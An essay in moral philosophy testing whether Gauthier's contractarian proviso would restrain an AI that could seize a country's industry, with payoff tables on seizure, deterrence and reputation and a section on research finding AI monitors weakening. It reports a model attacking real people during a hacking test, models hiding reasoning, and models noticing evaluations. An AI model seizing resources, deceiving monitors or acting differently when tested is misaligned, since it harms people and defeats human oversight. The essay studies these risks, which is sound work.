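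His payoffs run from 0 for the worst outcome to 3 for the best. When the two people choose differently, the refuser's score comes first.

| What two people do about unfair offers | Under Gauthier's narrow compliance | With Koons's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| One refuses, the other accepts | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Both accept | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Under Gauthier's version, a person always does better by accepting. With the amendment, if both refuse, anyone who switches to accepting drops from 3 to 1, because the person still refusing will no longer deal with them. If both accept, anyone who switches to refusing drops from 2 to 0, so both outcomes are stable. Koons thinks rational agents would coordinate on refusing, since they all prefer that outcome. That is plausible for two people who can talk to each other. Millions of farmers would need some assurance that most of the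 others would refuse too, and would then have to shun the neighbours who accepted.

In *The Visible Hand of Morality*, Danielson (1988) had already described a similar rule called selfsame cooperation, under which an agent cooperates with anyone committed to the same rule towards it. He wrote a version in the programming language Prolog to show that two agents can apply it to each other without an endless regress. He also cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who concluded that a social contract can be stable only if its members treat anyone who doesn't help punish defectors as a defector too.

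### The strong can refuse as well

Even if people all held out together, the stronger side could do the same. In the example of the masters and the slaves, slavery gives the masters five units and the slaves one. Both groups would prefer either the masters' deal, which gives them eight and the former slaves four, or the former slaves' deal, which gives each group six. Each group therefore has reason to commit in advance to refusing anything less than its share under its own deal. Whichever group commits first, and makes the commitment known, leaves the other with no better option than to accept, but if both commit, slavery would continue.

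So Gauthier has to show that the strong have reason to respect the weak's refusal of terms that reflect predation, instead of answering it with a refusal of their own. Showing that the weak would gain by refusing is not enough. The strong also lose less by holding out. The masters lose one unit if they go back to slavery instead of accepting six, while the slaves lose three if they go back instead of accepting four.

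Gauthier dismissed the masters' threat because carrying it out would leave them worse off. But his own theory includes agents who do things that leave them worse off at the time, such as a narrowly compliant person who turns down a profitable but unfair deal. If the former slaves can acquire a disposition to refuse even when refusing leaves them worse off, the masters can presumably acquire a similar disposition to carry out their threat.

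His better reply is that threats are wasteful. Agents who make and carry out threats do worse as a group than agents who have all given them up, so rational agents choosing their dispositions in advance would give them up. This argument is persuasive for agents who are about equally strong, or who do not yet know who will be stronger. An AI that already knows it can outlast everyone else has less to gain from a general ban on threats.

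### Paying for strength without predation

Gauthier warns that rewarding past predation will encourage more of it, which seems to give the strong a self-interested reason to keep the proviso. Koons models this as a game. If the starting point of the bargain includes what each side has taken, an agent that preys on a peaceful one scores 4 and its victim scores 1. Two peaceful agents score 3 each, and two predators score 2 each. Each agent does better by preying whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. If the starting point excludes what each side has taken, nobody gains by preying, and both get 3. Rational agents should therefore prefer Gauthier's starting point.

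Koons then finds a flaw in this argument. The parties could estimate what each would get in a fight and bargain from that, without fighting. They would base the estimate on each side's natural abilities and weaknesses, ignoring any weapons or defences it had built, so that nobody would gain by arming or raiding. Ann and Ben could then agree on fourteen units and six, as in Buchanan's truce, and Ann would get the larger share for being the better fighter, though she had never taken anything from Ben.

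The philosopher Paul Viminitz reaches a similar position by arguing that the right baseline is no agreement rather than no interaction. If talks between an AI and a group of farmers broke down, both sides would still be there, with the same land between them and the same ability to hurt each other. A self-interested party deciding whether to sign will compare the deal with that situation, and it has no obvious reason to care what it would have had if the other side had never existed.

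These objections separate two things that Gauthier wanted to exclude from the bargain, acts of predation and the power to commit them. His argument about waste is a good reason to exclude the acts, but not the power. On Koons's baseline, an AI would have no reason to seize the ports, because seizing them would not improve its terms. But people would still have to give it roughly what they would have given if it had seized them. It is also unclear how to apply his distinction between natural abilities and investments to an AI, since people or other machines built every ability it has. A thousand extra copies of it might count as part of its natural strength or as an investment, like an army.

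Koons does leave the weak some protection. He imagines one strong person who produces little and two weak people who are productive. If the strong one demands so much that the others would be better off without her, they can join forces and confine or kill her. So no party can expect a deal that leaves everyone else worse off than they would be cooperating without it. Koons presents this as a limit on what the strong can demand, and does not think it vindicates Gauthier's baseline. For people facing an AI, though, the result would be much the same as under the proviso, as long as they could confine the AI or switch it off.

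### An ideal chooser

Gauthier's second argument for the proviso (pages 258–259 of his book) does not depend on who is stronger. He imagines an ideal actor who must choose the rules of a society without knowing which member she is. As Uzan-Milofsky describes her, she knows the full range of human abilities and interests and every possible social arrangement. She wants as much as she can get for herself, but she must choose as if she were each of the people affected, not as if she had an equal chance of being any one of them.

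The ideal actor wants to interact with others only when she will benefit. Because she must choose from everyone's position at once, she can get this only from rules that benefit everyone. She will therefore forbid anyone to gain by making someone else worse off, which is the proviso. Lehning quotes Gauthier's claim that the proviso is the weakest constraint that makes interaction mutually advantageous wherever possible, and the strongest that leaves each person free to pursue their own interests. If we count AI systems as members of the society, the ideal actor must also choose from the position of an AI that could have seized everything. She would still have to forbid the seizure, because she must also choose from the position of the people who would lose their property.

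Lehning objects that Gauthier assumes what he is supposed to prove. Gauthier admits that the ideal actor has no desire to avoid taking advantage of people, and would do it if that were the best way to get what she wanted. Only the conditions under which she chooses prevent her from picking rules that allow it. But Gauthier set those conditions, and if they allow only rules that benefit everyone, she has to pick one. The conditions also don't obviously settle which baseline she would use. She could require that everyone gain compared with fighting, as Koons's bargainers do, rather than compared with one another's absence.

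Lehning makes the same charge against Gauthier's argument from actual bargaining. In that argument, the bargainers may differ in every physical and mental ability except bargaining skill, which Gauthier makes equal by having an ideally rational self represent each of them. Lehning calls this exception ad hoc. Danielson calls equal rationality "a suspiciously moral assumption" and suspects that Gauthier relies too heavily on indirect appeals to it. An AI that could out-negotiate any human would not meet this assumption.

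In Gauthier's defence, he uses the ideal actor to show that the rule self-interested agents have reason to keep is also impartial, not to give them a motive for keeping it. Lehning accepts that this was the aim but thinks neither half of the argument is strong enough. Uzan-Milofsky points out that constrained maximization is the one part of the theory that the ideal actor cannot choose, because whether complying benefits an agent depends on that agent's circumstances. A real AI knows that it is the AI, so it could accept everything Gauthier says about the ideal actor's choice and still have no reason to act on it.

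### Making the proviso part of the agreement

Uzan-Milofsky finds another circularity in the self-interested argument. Suppose that, of the two people who fish the same river, the upstream fisher dumps waste that costs the downstream one $30 a day, and a cleaner method would cost the upstream fisher $10. Switching is efficient whether the upstream fisher bears that cost or the downstream fisher pays $10 to stop the dumping. Gauthier says that the upstream fisher should pay, because a general practice of dumping waste without regard for others would not benefit everyone in proportion to what they contribute, as his bargaining rule requires. But that rule measures benefits from the initial bargaining position, which the proviso is supposed to determine. The parties would have to endorse the rule before they knew their initial positions, as though behind a veil of ignorance like Rawls's.

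Danielson also doubts whether efficiency could justify the proviso. He cites the economist Hal Varian, who argued against Nozick that a market can be efficient without Nozick's kind of property rights. Danielson thinks this criticism is stronger against Gauthier, who does not claim that property rights or the proviso have any moral standing of their own. If cooperation can be efficient without them, Gauthier has little other basis for justifying them.

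Narveson avoids both circles by treating the proviso as what the parties agree on, so it no longer has to come before the bargain and nobody needs a moral reason to accept it. People who can hurt one another agree to stop because they all gain by it. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally good fighters, and raids and defence leave them with nine units each. If both gave up raiding, each would have ten, so both have reason to agree to the proviso.

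But this defence has the limits of any other agreement for mutual advantage. When Ann is the better fighter, she would lose three units a day by keeping the proviso. She might accept peace if Ben gave her enough to make up for the loss, but that would be the unequal truce that Gauthier wanted to rule out. Narveson's version gives Ann a reason to keep the proviso only if she has enough to fear from Ben.

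Gauthier later gave up parts of his original argument. Uzan-Milofsky reports that during the 1990s Gauthier came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong place to start. He turned to the assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, so the main difficulty is trust. In "Twenty-Five On", his 2013 restatement of the theory, he replaced constrained maximization with what he calls Pareto optimization. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and rational agents now look for such an outcome together instead of each making the best reply to the others. This does not settle the dispute between the masters and the slaves, because a split of eight units and four is Pareto-optimal and so is a split of six each, since both use all twelve units.

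In the same article, Gauthier addresses the objection that nobody took part in the bargain he describes, so nobody has agreed to keep it. He replies that following the principles people would have agreed on brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) disputes how much practical guidance the revised theory can offer, arguing that it is further from real circumstances than Gauthier supposes. Gauthier's reply also appeals to a desire for voluntary association, which a self-interested agent need not have. People who value a society based on consent may find the reply attractive, but an AI that is doing well by force would need a further reason to care whether its relations with people were voluntary.

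## Would it restrain an AI that could seize first and bargain later?

An AI that doesn't care about the proviso might still hold back because the people it robbed would refuse to work with it afterwards. This deters only an AI that expects them to refuse and would lose enough if they did.

### What a seizure is worth

Suppose an AI produces 40 units a year and the people of a country produce 60, and each would produce the same if the other did not exist. Together they could produce 140. If they split the surplus of 40 equally, the AI gets 60 and the people get 80.

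Suppose that the AI seizes the mines, factories and power stations before any talks. The technicians flee or stop work, and the AI cannot run most of what it has taken. It rises only to 50, while the people fall to 10. The seizure breaks Gauthier's proviso, since the AI now has more than 40 and the people have less than 60. If the people bargain from this position, cooperation adds 80 units to the remaining 60, and an equal split of the gain leaves the AI with 90 and the people with 50. If they refuse, the AI stays at 50, ten less than an honest bargain would have given it.

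A less dependent AI has robots that can run most of what it seizes. The seizure leaves it with 85 units a year and the people with 10. If the people then bargain with it, it gets 107.5 and they get 32.5. If they refuse ever to work with it again, it gets 22.5 units a year less than that, but still more than the 60 it would have had by bargaining honestly.

An AI that does not know what people will do must weigh the two outcomes. The table shows how likely permanent refusal must be before the AI does better by bargaining honestly. In every row, the seizure leaves the people with 10.

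| AI's output after the seizure, if people refuse | AI's share if people bargain | Chance of refusal needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | Over 27% |
| 40 | 85 | Over 56% |
| 50 | 90 | Over 75% |
| 55 | 92.5 | Over 87% |
| 85 | 107.5 | Even certain refusal is not enough |

In the first row, the seizure halves what the AI can produce by itself, but it would still be slightly better for the AI on average than honesty if there were a three in four chance that people would give in.

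The former slaves in Gauthier's parable held out only for uncoerced terms, which here would be 60 for the AI and 80 for the people. The dependent AI has reason to accept, because 60 is better than 50. But if it expects people to hold out only for those terms, it risks only what it forgoes during the dispute by trying a seizure first. It gets 60 if people insist on uncoerced terms and 90 if they don't. To deter it, people would have to be ready to refuse permanently or to demand more than 80.

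### Would people go on refusing?

If the dispossessed refuse the AI's terms, they are left with 10 units a year instead of 50. The AI also misses out on 40, staying at 50 instead of rising to 90, but it is still better off than before the seizure.

The people may not be able to live on 10 units. If they need 20 a year for food, heat and medicine, a reserve of 30 units would cover the shortfall for three years. The AI would have 50 units a year during that time instead of the 60 it could have had on honest terms, so it would lose 30 units by waiting. It would make that up in its first year at 90. An AI that knew the size of the reserve would have good reason to wait, and it might seize the reserve as well.

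People also have to refuse together. Suppose the country has five regions of equal size, each left with two units, and the gains from cooperation depend on how many of them sign. A region that signs alone goes from two units to ten, and the AI gains eight, which brings it to 58, still short of 60. A second signature brings it to 66. Keeping the AI below 60 therefore requires at least four of the five regions to refuse, although each could have five times as much by signing.

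Koons's rule of shunning anyone who accepts unfair terms works less well after one party has become a predator. In his three-person version of the game, two players who refuse a third player's demand for most of the gains can still cooperate with each other and score 2 each. If one of them joins the third player, the one who joins still scores 2 and the one who stays scores 0. If both join, they score 3 each. A refuser therefore never scores less by joining, and risks scoring 0 by staying.

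Being shunned also matters less after a seizure. Before it, people produced 60 units without the AI, so exclusion from their economy would have been a serious loss. Afterwards they produce only 10, so someone who can make a living from the AI loses very little by being excluded.

The AI could also recruit allies before it seized anything. Koons describes how an autocrat bargains first with a small band of supporters, then with an army and officials, and finally with everyone else. By then the coalition has a near monopoly on force and communications. In one of his examples, three people who bargain separately get 2 each. If two of them form a bloc before bargaining with the third, they get 3 each and the outsider gets 1.5. An AI that made generous offers to the technicians could keep the power stations running through the seizure. Even without robots, that might leave it with 85 instead of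 50.

Koons thinks members of such a bloc have some reason to be careful, because conditions change and they could later end up outside it. If they dislike risk enough, they may prefer a rule against all such blocs. Technicians whose work the AI was learning to do would have particular reason to worry. But Koons accepts that a group with a lasting technical advantage may see little danger of becoming the victim, and the AI is more likely than the technicians to have that advantage.

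### Making the AI give it back

Restitution would make the threat of refusal more effective, because the AI would lose from the seizure even if the two sides later reached an agreement. Lehning explains that under the proviso, the AI would owe full compensation. Suppose the dependent AI gives up after a year, during which people had only 10 units. They would have had 60 without the AI, so it owes them 50. They would have had 80 under an honest bargain, but the AI does not owe them the extra 20, because under the proviso it counts as a benefit they failed to receive.

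The AI can get 50 a year by walking away and 60 under honest terms, so it will pay at most 10 a year in compensation. It would clear the debt in five years at that rate, without interest. It would lose 10 units during the year of the dispute and 50 in repayments. A loss of 60 units, a full year's income under the honest bargain, might well deter it.

It would be hard to get people to insist on the payment. Suppose the AI offers to return to honest terms at once but refuses to pay compensation. People get 80 units that year if they accept and 10 if they hold out. By holding out for one more year, they would therefore lose 70 units, more than the 50 they are claiming. An AI that foresaw this could expect them to drop the claim.

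The claim may also weaken with time. Koons treats the choice of a standard of fairness as a coordination problem, in which people settle on whatever stands out, often because they already follow it. He borrows David Hume's example of rowers who keep to a stroke once they have fallen into it. Just after the seizure, the previous holdings would be the obvious standard. Twenty years later, people would have built businesses and signed contracts based on the new ones. Those who wanted to restore the old holdings would have to agree on which date to go back to and who should inherit the claims of people who had died.

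People cannot get full restitution from the less dependent AI as long as it puts its own output first. It will accept nothing below 85, so people can get at most 55 of the 140 units, which is less than the 60 they had before the seizure. Gauthier subordinates the proviso to mutual benefit, so he thought the weaker side in such a case should accept a deal that violates the proviso, because it would be worse off with no deal. People would have reason to take the 32.5 units, and the AI would know this before it seized anything.

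Gauthier did not claim that his argument worked between parties as unequal as these. Lehning quotes his statement that "Morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals", and Gauthier conceded that differences in technology undermine the equality he assumed. In a theory of human morality, this concession might affect only awkward cases such as colonial conquest, but it applies directly to an AI that can take over a country's industry, which is the central case here.

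### Reputation and later dealings

If an AI has other partners, robbing people puts those relationships at risk too. In a note, Koons cites work on reputation by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Their results suggest that agents who do whatever benefits them most can behave as if they were constrained, provided that others observe them and think they may really be constrained. An AI might therefore leave people's property alone to protect its reputation, without acquiring the disposition that Gauthier recommends.

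Suppose ten countries are each in the position described above, and the AI deals with them separately. If it seizes one country's industry and the people there give in, it gains 30 units a year. It loses 20 for each other country that stops trading with it, so if two stop, it is worse off than if it had seized nothing. This condition is much easier to meet than four regions out of five holding out in poverty, because the countries that stop trading still have their own 60 units to live on.

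This restraint works only if the other countries find out about the seizure and the AI cannot reach them. If it could seize all ten at once, only its victims would be left to break off trade. The prospect of future trade also matters less as the AI needs people less. An AI that expects to do without them in five years has only five years of trade to lose, and may delay the seizure rather than abandon it.

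The restraint could be stronger for an AI that is one of many copies. A theft by one copy is evidence about every other copy, so people might reasonably stop dealing with all of them. But the developer could release a new version and say that the old record no longer applies.

People can build a reputation too. If a country expects to meet more AI systems that could rob it, it may be worth losing 70 units to hold out against the first for another year, because the others may then leave it alone. This gives people a reason to insist on restitution even when the payment would not cover their losses. But it works only if the country survives the first seizure with enough left to protect, and if other AI systems are watching whose plans do not depend on the first one's success.

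### Can people read an AI in advance?

Recognising in advance that an AI is disposed to seize property could restrain it even where refusing to give in after a seizure could not. People could keep such an AI away from the power stations, leaving it with only its original 40 units. Suppose people always give in after a seizure, so that a dependent AI gets 90 if it succeeds. It would still do better by being honest if people would recognise a predator more than 60% of the time. For the less dependent AI, which would get 107.5, the threshold is about 70%.

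These figures assume that people never exclude an honest AI by mistake. If they did so one time in five, an honest AI could expect 56 units instead of 60, and the required detection rates would rise to 68% and 76%. Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization likewise depends on how well people can tell honest agents from dishonest ones.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that monitoring AI systems is becoming harder in some respects. A common practice is to use one AI to watch another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence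 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

One likely reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who judges such a system by its written reasoning therefore has less evidence than they would have had with earlier models.

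Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed in a security simulation. The monitor caught 81% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 49% when it also saw the full written reasoning. The first rate would be more than enough to deter either AI in the example, while the second would deter neither. The test is only loosely comparable to the example, because the monitor was looking for past violations, whereas people would need to judge the AI before it acted. OpenAI did not disclose how many records these percentages cover or why the monitor did worse when it saw the reasoning.

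Asking a model what it would do is an unreliable substitute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking abilities, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. The researchers recreated the situation in simulations, where the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

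This complicates Gauthier's idea of translucency, which assumes that an agent has a settled disposition that others can see more or less clearly. An AI might object to robbing real people whenever asked, then persuade itself that the people in front of it were not real. An observer could understand its stated principles correctly and still be wrong about what it would do with access to a power station.

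Tests of behaviour have a related weakness, since a model may notice that it is being tested. According to Exame, OpenAI found that six models voiced this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic looked for signs of the same awareness inside its models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

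Awareness of being tested need not make models look better than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them. This is encouraging about ordinary work but weaker evidence about a seizure, because a model that heeds warnings while editing code has not faced an opportunity to take over a country's industry. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to show up in routine use, or too damaging to risk there. It uses other AI agents to search for these failures by varying a model's tasks and surroundings.

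People can examine an AI's internal activity more directly than they can examine each other's. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into readable text. When they used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The slaves in Gauthier's parable had no comparable way to find out what the masters were thinking. Lindsey considers methods that inspect internal activity more urgent now that a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less.

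People would have to keep repeating this work. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The next generation may also depend less on human labour. If a seizure would leave it with 85 units instead of 50, refusal would no longer deter it, and people would need to recognise a predator 70% of the time instead of 60%.

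## Does it say anything to an AI that never needs human cooperation?

An AI that can produce everything it wants without people loses nothing if they refuse to work with it after it dispossesses them. Gauthier also addressed his proviso only to agents who hope to cooperate, and this AI has no reason to hope for that.

### A rule for cooperators

The proviso forbids taking advantage only of "any other co-operator", so whom it protects depends on who counts as a co-operator. In a 1982 article that Lehning quotes, Gauthier says that each party must benefit "from the presence of every other co-operator". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that anyone who wants to be included must be able to add to what the group produces, or at least to threaten its stability.

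Suppose a town of technicians adds 20 units a year to an AI's output, and the AI supplies them with five units in food and power. Both sides gain, so the proviso protects the technicians' houses. The AI's robots then improve until the technicians add only four units but still need five. They work as hard as before and have harmed nobody, but the proviso no longer protects them because the AI doesn't benefit from their presence.

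An earlier agreement could protect the technicians for longer. Suppose the AI promised them five units a year for ten years, and their work adds 20 units a year for the first six years and nothing for the last four. After paying them, the AI gains 90 units over the first six years and loses 20 over the last four. A constrained maximizer would keep paying until the end, because it gains from the agreement as a whole. But the agreement protects only people who had something to offer when the AI signed it, and only for the term they negotiated.

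Gauthier's argument from the ideal actor, who chooses rules without knowing which member of society she is, has the same limit. In the passage Lehning quotes, the ideal actor forbids taking advantage only "supposing the possibility of mutual benefit". If no arrangement could benefit both the AI and people, Gauthier has not shown that the ideal actor would choose the proviso.

Gauthier says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (p. 268, quoted in Sugden 2019, *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*). He accepts that this conflicts with what most people see as plain duties. He was thinking of those who have little to offer ordinary adults, but ordinary adults would likewise have little to offer a self-sufficient AI. Early in the book he observes that humans benefit from horses without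 cooperating with them. He adds that when two parties are very unequal, for example in technology, one may do best by coercing the other, and on his theory it then has no reason to refrain.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf thinks Gauthier still assumes too much by letting the parties begin with property rights that limit what they may do to each other (quoted in Eriksson 2022, *Sharing with the vulnerable?*). Vanderschraaf would count those rights among the benefits of cooperation. If he is right, people have no property rights against an AI until they and the AI have begun to cooperate.

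### Hobbes, Hume and the slave contract

Hobbes had already tied the case for peace to a rough equality between people. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argues that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by plotting in secret or by joining with others. People are equal in the danger they pose to each other, whether or not they are useful. A man who produces nothing can still stab a sleeping king, so the king has a reason to want peace with him.

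In a later chapter, on the authority of God, Hobbes also says that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit. On this view, a self-sufficient AI would still have a reason to seek peace if people could destroy it. But an AI running in a thousand places would be much harder to destroy than a king, who can be killed in his sleep, and if nobody could harm the AI at all, Hobbes's argument would give it no reason to seek peace.

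David Hume drew a similar conclusion about justice in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and can never make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property rights against us.

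Hume's creatures are powerless in a different way from the people Gauthier leaves out. Eriksson distinguishes being unable to contribute from being unable to threaten or inconvenience anyone. Hume's creatures cannot threaten or inconvenience anyone, but Hume does not say that they are useless. On his account, an AI could therefore profit from people's labour and still owe them no justice, provided they had no way to resist.

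Sugden reconstructs Hume's idea of a convention as four conditions: everyone follows the rule, everyone expects the others to follow it, each person prefers to follow it if the others do, and everyone prefers having the rule to having none. Suppose an AI has 30 units of ore and sunlight and people have 70. If the AI could take the rest without losing anything, it would not meet the last two conditions, because it would have 30 units under a rule protecting possession and 100 without one.

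Sugden argues that Hume took duties of humanity, including gentle usage, as seriously as duties of justice. On this reading, a father's duty to care for his children is as strict as a debtor's duty to repay. The two kinds of duty differ in the feelings they come from. For Hume, moral obligation consists in feelings of approval and blame, and we blame someone who neglects the helpless because we expect a decent person to feel for them. We could blame an AI that starved people, but if it felt no sympathy for them, Hume's account would give it no motive to feed them.

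Hume applied his example to the Europeans in the Americas. He wrote that they were so much stronger than the native peoples that they were "tempted to imagine" themselves in this position, and abandoned justice and even humanity. Sugden finds it hard to see how Hume could show that their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane, since Hume says no more about it. One possible answer is that the Europeans were mistaken about their position, because native peoples could and did resist. But then the injustice depends on the Europeans having misjudged their relative strength, a mistake that an AI that judged its strength correctly would not have made.

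James Buchanan, whose truce between raiders gave Ann the larger share, took this reasoning further in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He argued that if people differ enough in strength, the strong may be able to eliminate the weak and take everything. Or the strong may prefer to let the weak live and work, and seize whatever the weak produce beyond bare subsistence. Both sides can then improve on that position through an agreement Buchanan compared to a slave contract, in which the weak agree to work for the strong and are allowed to keep a little more than they need to survive.

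Suppose the weak produce ten units and need three to live. The strong can seize the other seven but use up two in doing so, which leaves them with five. If the weak hand over six voluntarily and keep four, both sides are one unit better off. A self-sufficient AI would have no use for the six units, so people could not get even these terms. It might leave them alone if they held nothing it wanted, but if they held land or ore it could use, it would have a reason to remove them and nothing to gain by keeping them.

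### Big and Little

Critics of Gauthier can use a case about two men called Big and Little. Each can either create one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. Big can also get three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Big cares only about his own happiness.

| What they do | Big's happy days | Little's happy days |
|---|---|---|
| Each looks after himself | 1 | 1 |
| Each gives to the other | 2 | 2 |
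| Little gives, Big looks after himself | 3 | 0 |
| Big burns Little | 3 | Burned alive |

Big has no reason to accept the obvious bargain, in which each gives to the other and both double what they have, because he gets more by burning Little. The less Little can contribute, the less Big has to get from burning him to prefer it. If Little could give Big only 1.1 days in a mutual exchange, Big would rather burn him for 1.2. If Little could give nothing, Big would burn him for anything more than the one day Big can create alone.

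In the third row, Little has a desperate way out. If he gives Big his two days and asks for nothing in return, Big has three days, as many as he would get from burning Little. Even when Little can give only 1.1 days, working for nothing would bring Big's total to 2.1, which is more than 1.2. This is Buchanan's slave contract again, and it may save Little's life as long as he has something to give.

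Big violates the proviso as worded, because Little is far worse off than he would be without Big, and Big is better off than he would be without Little. But the rule is not addressed to Big, because he does not intend to cooperate with Little. It also does not bind an AI that takes people's 70 units of ore and sunlight, both because the wording seems to permit the seizure and because the AI has no wish to cooperate with them.

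Big probably would have agreed to spare Little if he had not known which of them he was going to be. But he would also have agreed to burn Little if someone had offered him enough money, and he made neither agreement. A defender of Little who appeals to the first needs to explain why Big should keep it and ignore the second. Gauthier's bargainers, unlike the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, know who they are.

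An advanced AI might be in the same position toward people as Big is toward Little. Big gains by burning Little and has made no mistake in his reasoning, so greater intelligence would only help him see the gain sooner. A sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore not necessarily work out for itself that it should treat people fairly, as those who hope that morality follows from game theory may expect. A real AI might have goals that Big lacks, or enemies who would punish it, but then those goals or enemies would restrain it, rather than its intelligence.

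### Would the AI be doing anything wrong?

Big may still do something terribly wrong even though the proviso does not apply to him, just as burglary is wrong even though building regulations do not forbid it. A theory of fair bargaining may leave some wrongs to be explained by other parts of morality, as Hume did when he appealed to duties of humanity. Sugden also quotes Rawls's warning not to expect any account of justice to "cover all cases of right and wrong".

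Gauthier cannot give this reply as easily, because his theory is built on self-interest and has no separate principle of humanity to add. He still does not have to call Big innocent, because he says we may condemn coercion wherever we find it. But he says our condemnation can appeal to a rationally grounded morality only where both sides could benefit from cooperating. On his theory, people could condemn an AI that took everything from them, but they could not show that it had acted irrationally.

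Even where Gauthier's theory condemns an attack, it gives an odd reason. If an AI robs people who could have been useful partners, its mistake is following a policy that loses it the gains of cooperation. The victims' suffering matters only because they would have bargained to avoid it. Most people would say the suffering was itself a reason not to rob them. The theory also gives standing to anything that can bargain and has something to offer, so two machines without feelings could owe each other fair terms while owing nothing to people who could suffer but had nothing to trade.

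The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Brian Barry think this kind of exclusion shows that justice cannot be a matter of mutual advantage. In a 1990 article, Buchanan called the view he opposed "justice as reciprocity" and contrasted it with subject-centred justice, on which people have basic rights because of their needs and other features of their own, whether or not they can help or harm anyone else. Barry objected that we most expect justice to apply where power is extremely unequal, so a theory that stops applying there misses the point of having a concept of justice.

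In a passage Lehning quotes, Barry also imagines a society whose members produce no more by working together than they would separately. He uses it to show that a theory of justice need not ask what each person could have obtained alone. People and a self-sufficient AI would form a society much like the one Barry imagines. They would produce no surplus together, but they would still have to settle who could use the land, the rivers and the ore. If questions of justice arise there, justice cannot be only a set of rules for dividing a surplus.

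A committed contractarian could answer that our intuitions about the powerless are wrong. Gauthier partly gives this answer when he accepts that his morality departs from plain duties. But it is hard to accept if it implies that people born with severe disabilities have no claims of justice. Allen Buchanan and Barry offer good grounds for condemning an AI that seized everything, because people would have needs and interests however weak they were. They do not show that an AI indifferent to those needs would advance its own goals by respecting them. A moral realist might say that the AI had a reason to respect them anyway, but not one that it would have to care about.

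Sugden's own work suggests another basis for condemnation. If everyone follows a rule, expects others to follow it, and prefers that they do, people come to see following it as an obligation. Anyone who breaks the rule provokes resentment, even if they gain by it, and bystanders share that resentment. An AI that had left people's property alone for 20 years might therefore provoke justified resentment by suddenly taking it. But an AI that seized everything on its first day would never have taken part in the practice, and either AI might be indifferent to resentment.

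### A game that protects the powerless

In *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf tries to show that mutual advantage can protect the powerless. As Weithman (2021) summarises the theory in *Justice & its motives*, justice consists of conventions that people follow because each sees that doing so is in their interest. Theories of this kind usually assume that only those who contribute may benefit. Vanderschraaf drops this assumption and requires only that those who can contribute do so.

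Eriksson defends this step with a game in which members of a community meet repeatedly in changing pairs, with no fixed end. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other person. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, so that neither gets anything. An inactive recipient can only take what the provider gives. Members' roles are random in each round.

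Members share half with anyone who is innocent, meaning anyone who has always shared half with other innocent people. A provider who gives an innocent person less becomes guilty. Later providers give guilty people nothing, and active recipients reject any offer from a guilty person. Because everyone is inactive some of the time, everyone does better under this rule than under one that lets providers ignore inactive recipients.

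Vanderschraaf also considers someone who, as a provider, only ever meets inactive recipients. This person still gains from the rule if they are inactive themselves more than 29.29% of the time. One can reproduce the figure by supposing that a whole good is worth 1 to its owner and half of it is worth about 0.71. Giving away half then costs a provider 0.29, while receiving half brings an inactive recipient 0.71. For someone who is inactive for a share t of the time and a provider for the rest, universal sharing pays when

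0.71t > 0.29(1 − t),

which is true when t is greater than about 0.29.

Eriksson finds this persuasive for people who take turns at being powerless. But some people are always inactive, and the others can usually tell who they are. Providers would do even better under a rule of sharing with everyone except these people, because they would save 0.29 each time they met one. Vanderschraaf can keep providers sharing by having other members punish those who refuse. Eriksson replies that suitable punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, and that Vanderschraaf has not explained why self-interested people would set up this system.

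The game is even less help against a self-sufficient AI. Such an AI is always the provider, so its t is zero. It loses 0.29 every time it shares with people and never gets anything back. If people cannot destroy what it produces, they are all inactive recipients and cannot punish it. The answer would be different for an AI that expected to be at the mercy of a stronger AI for much of the time.

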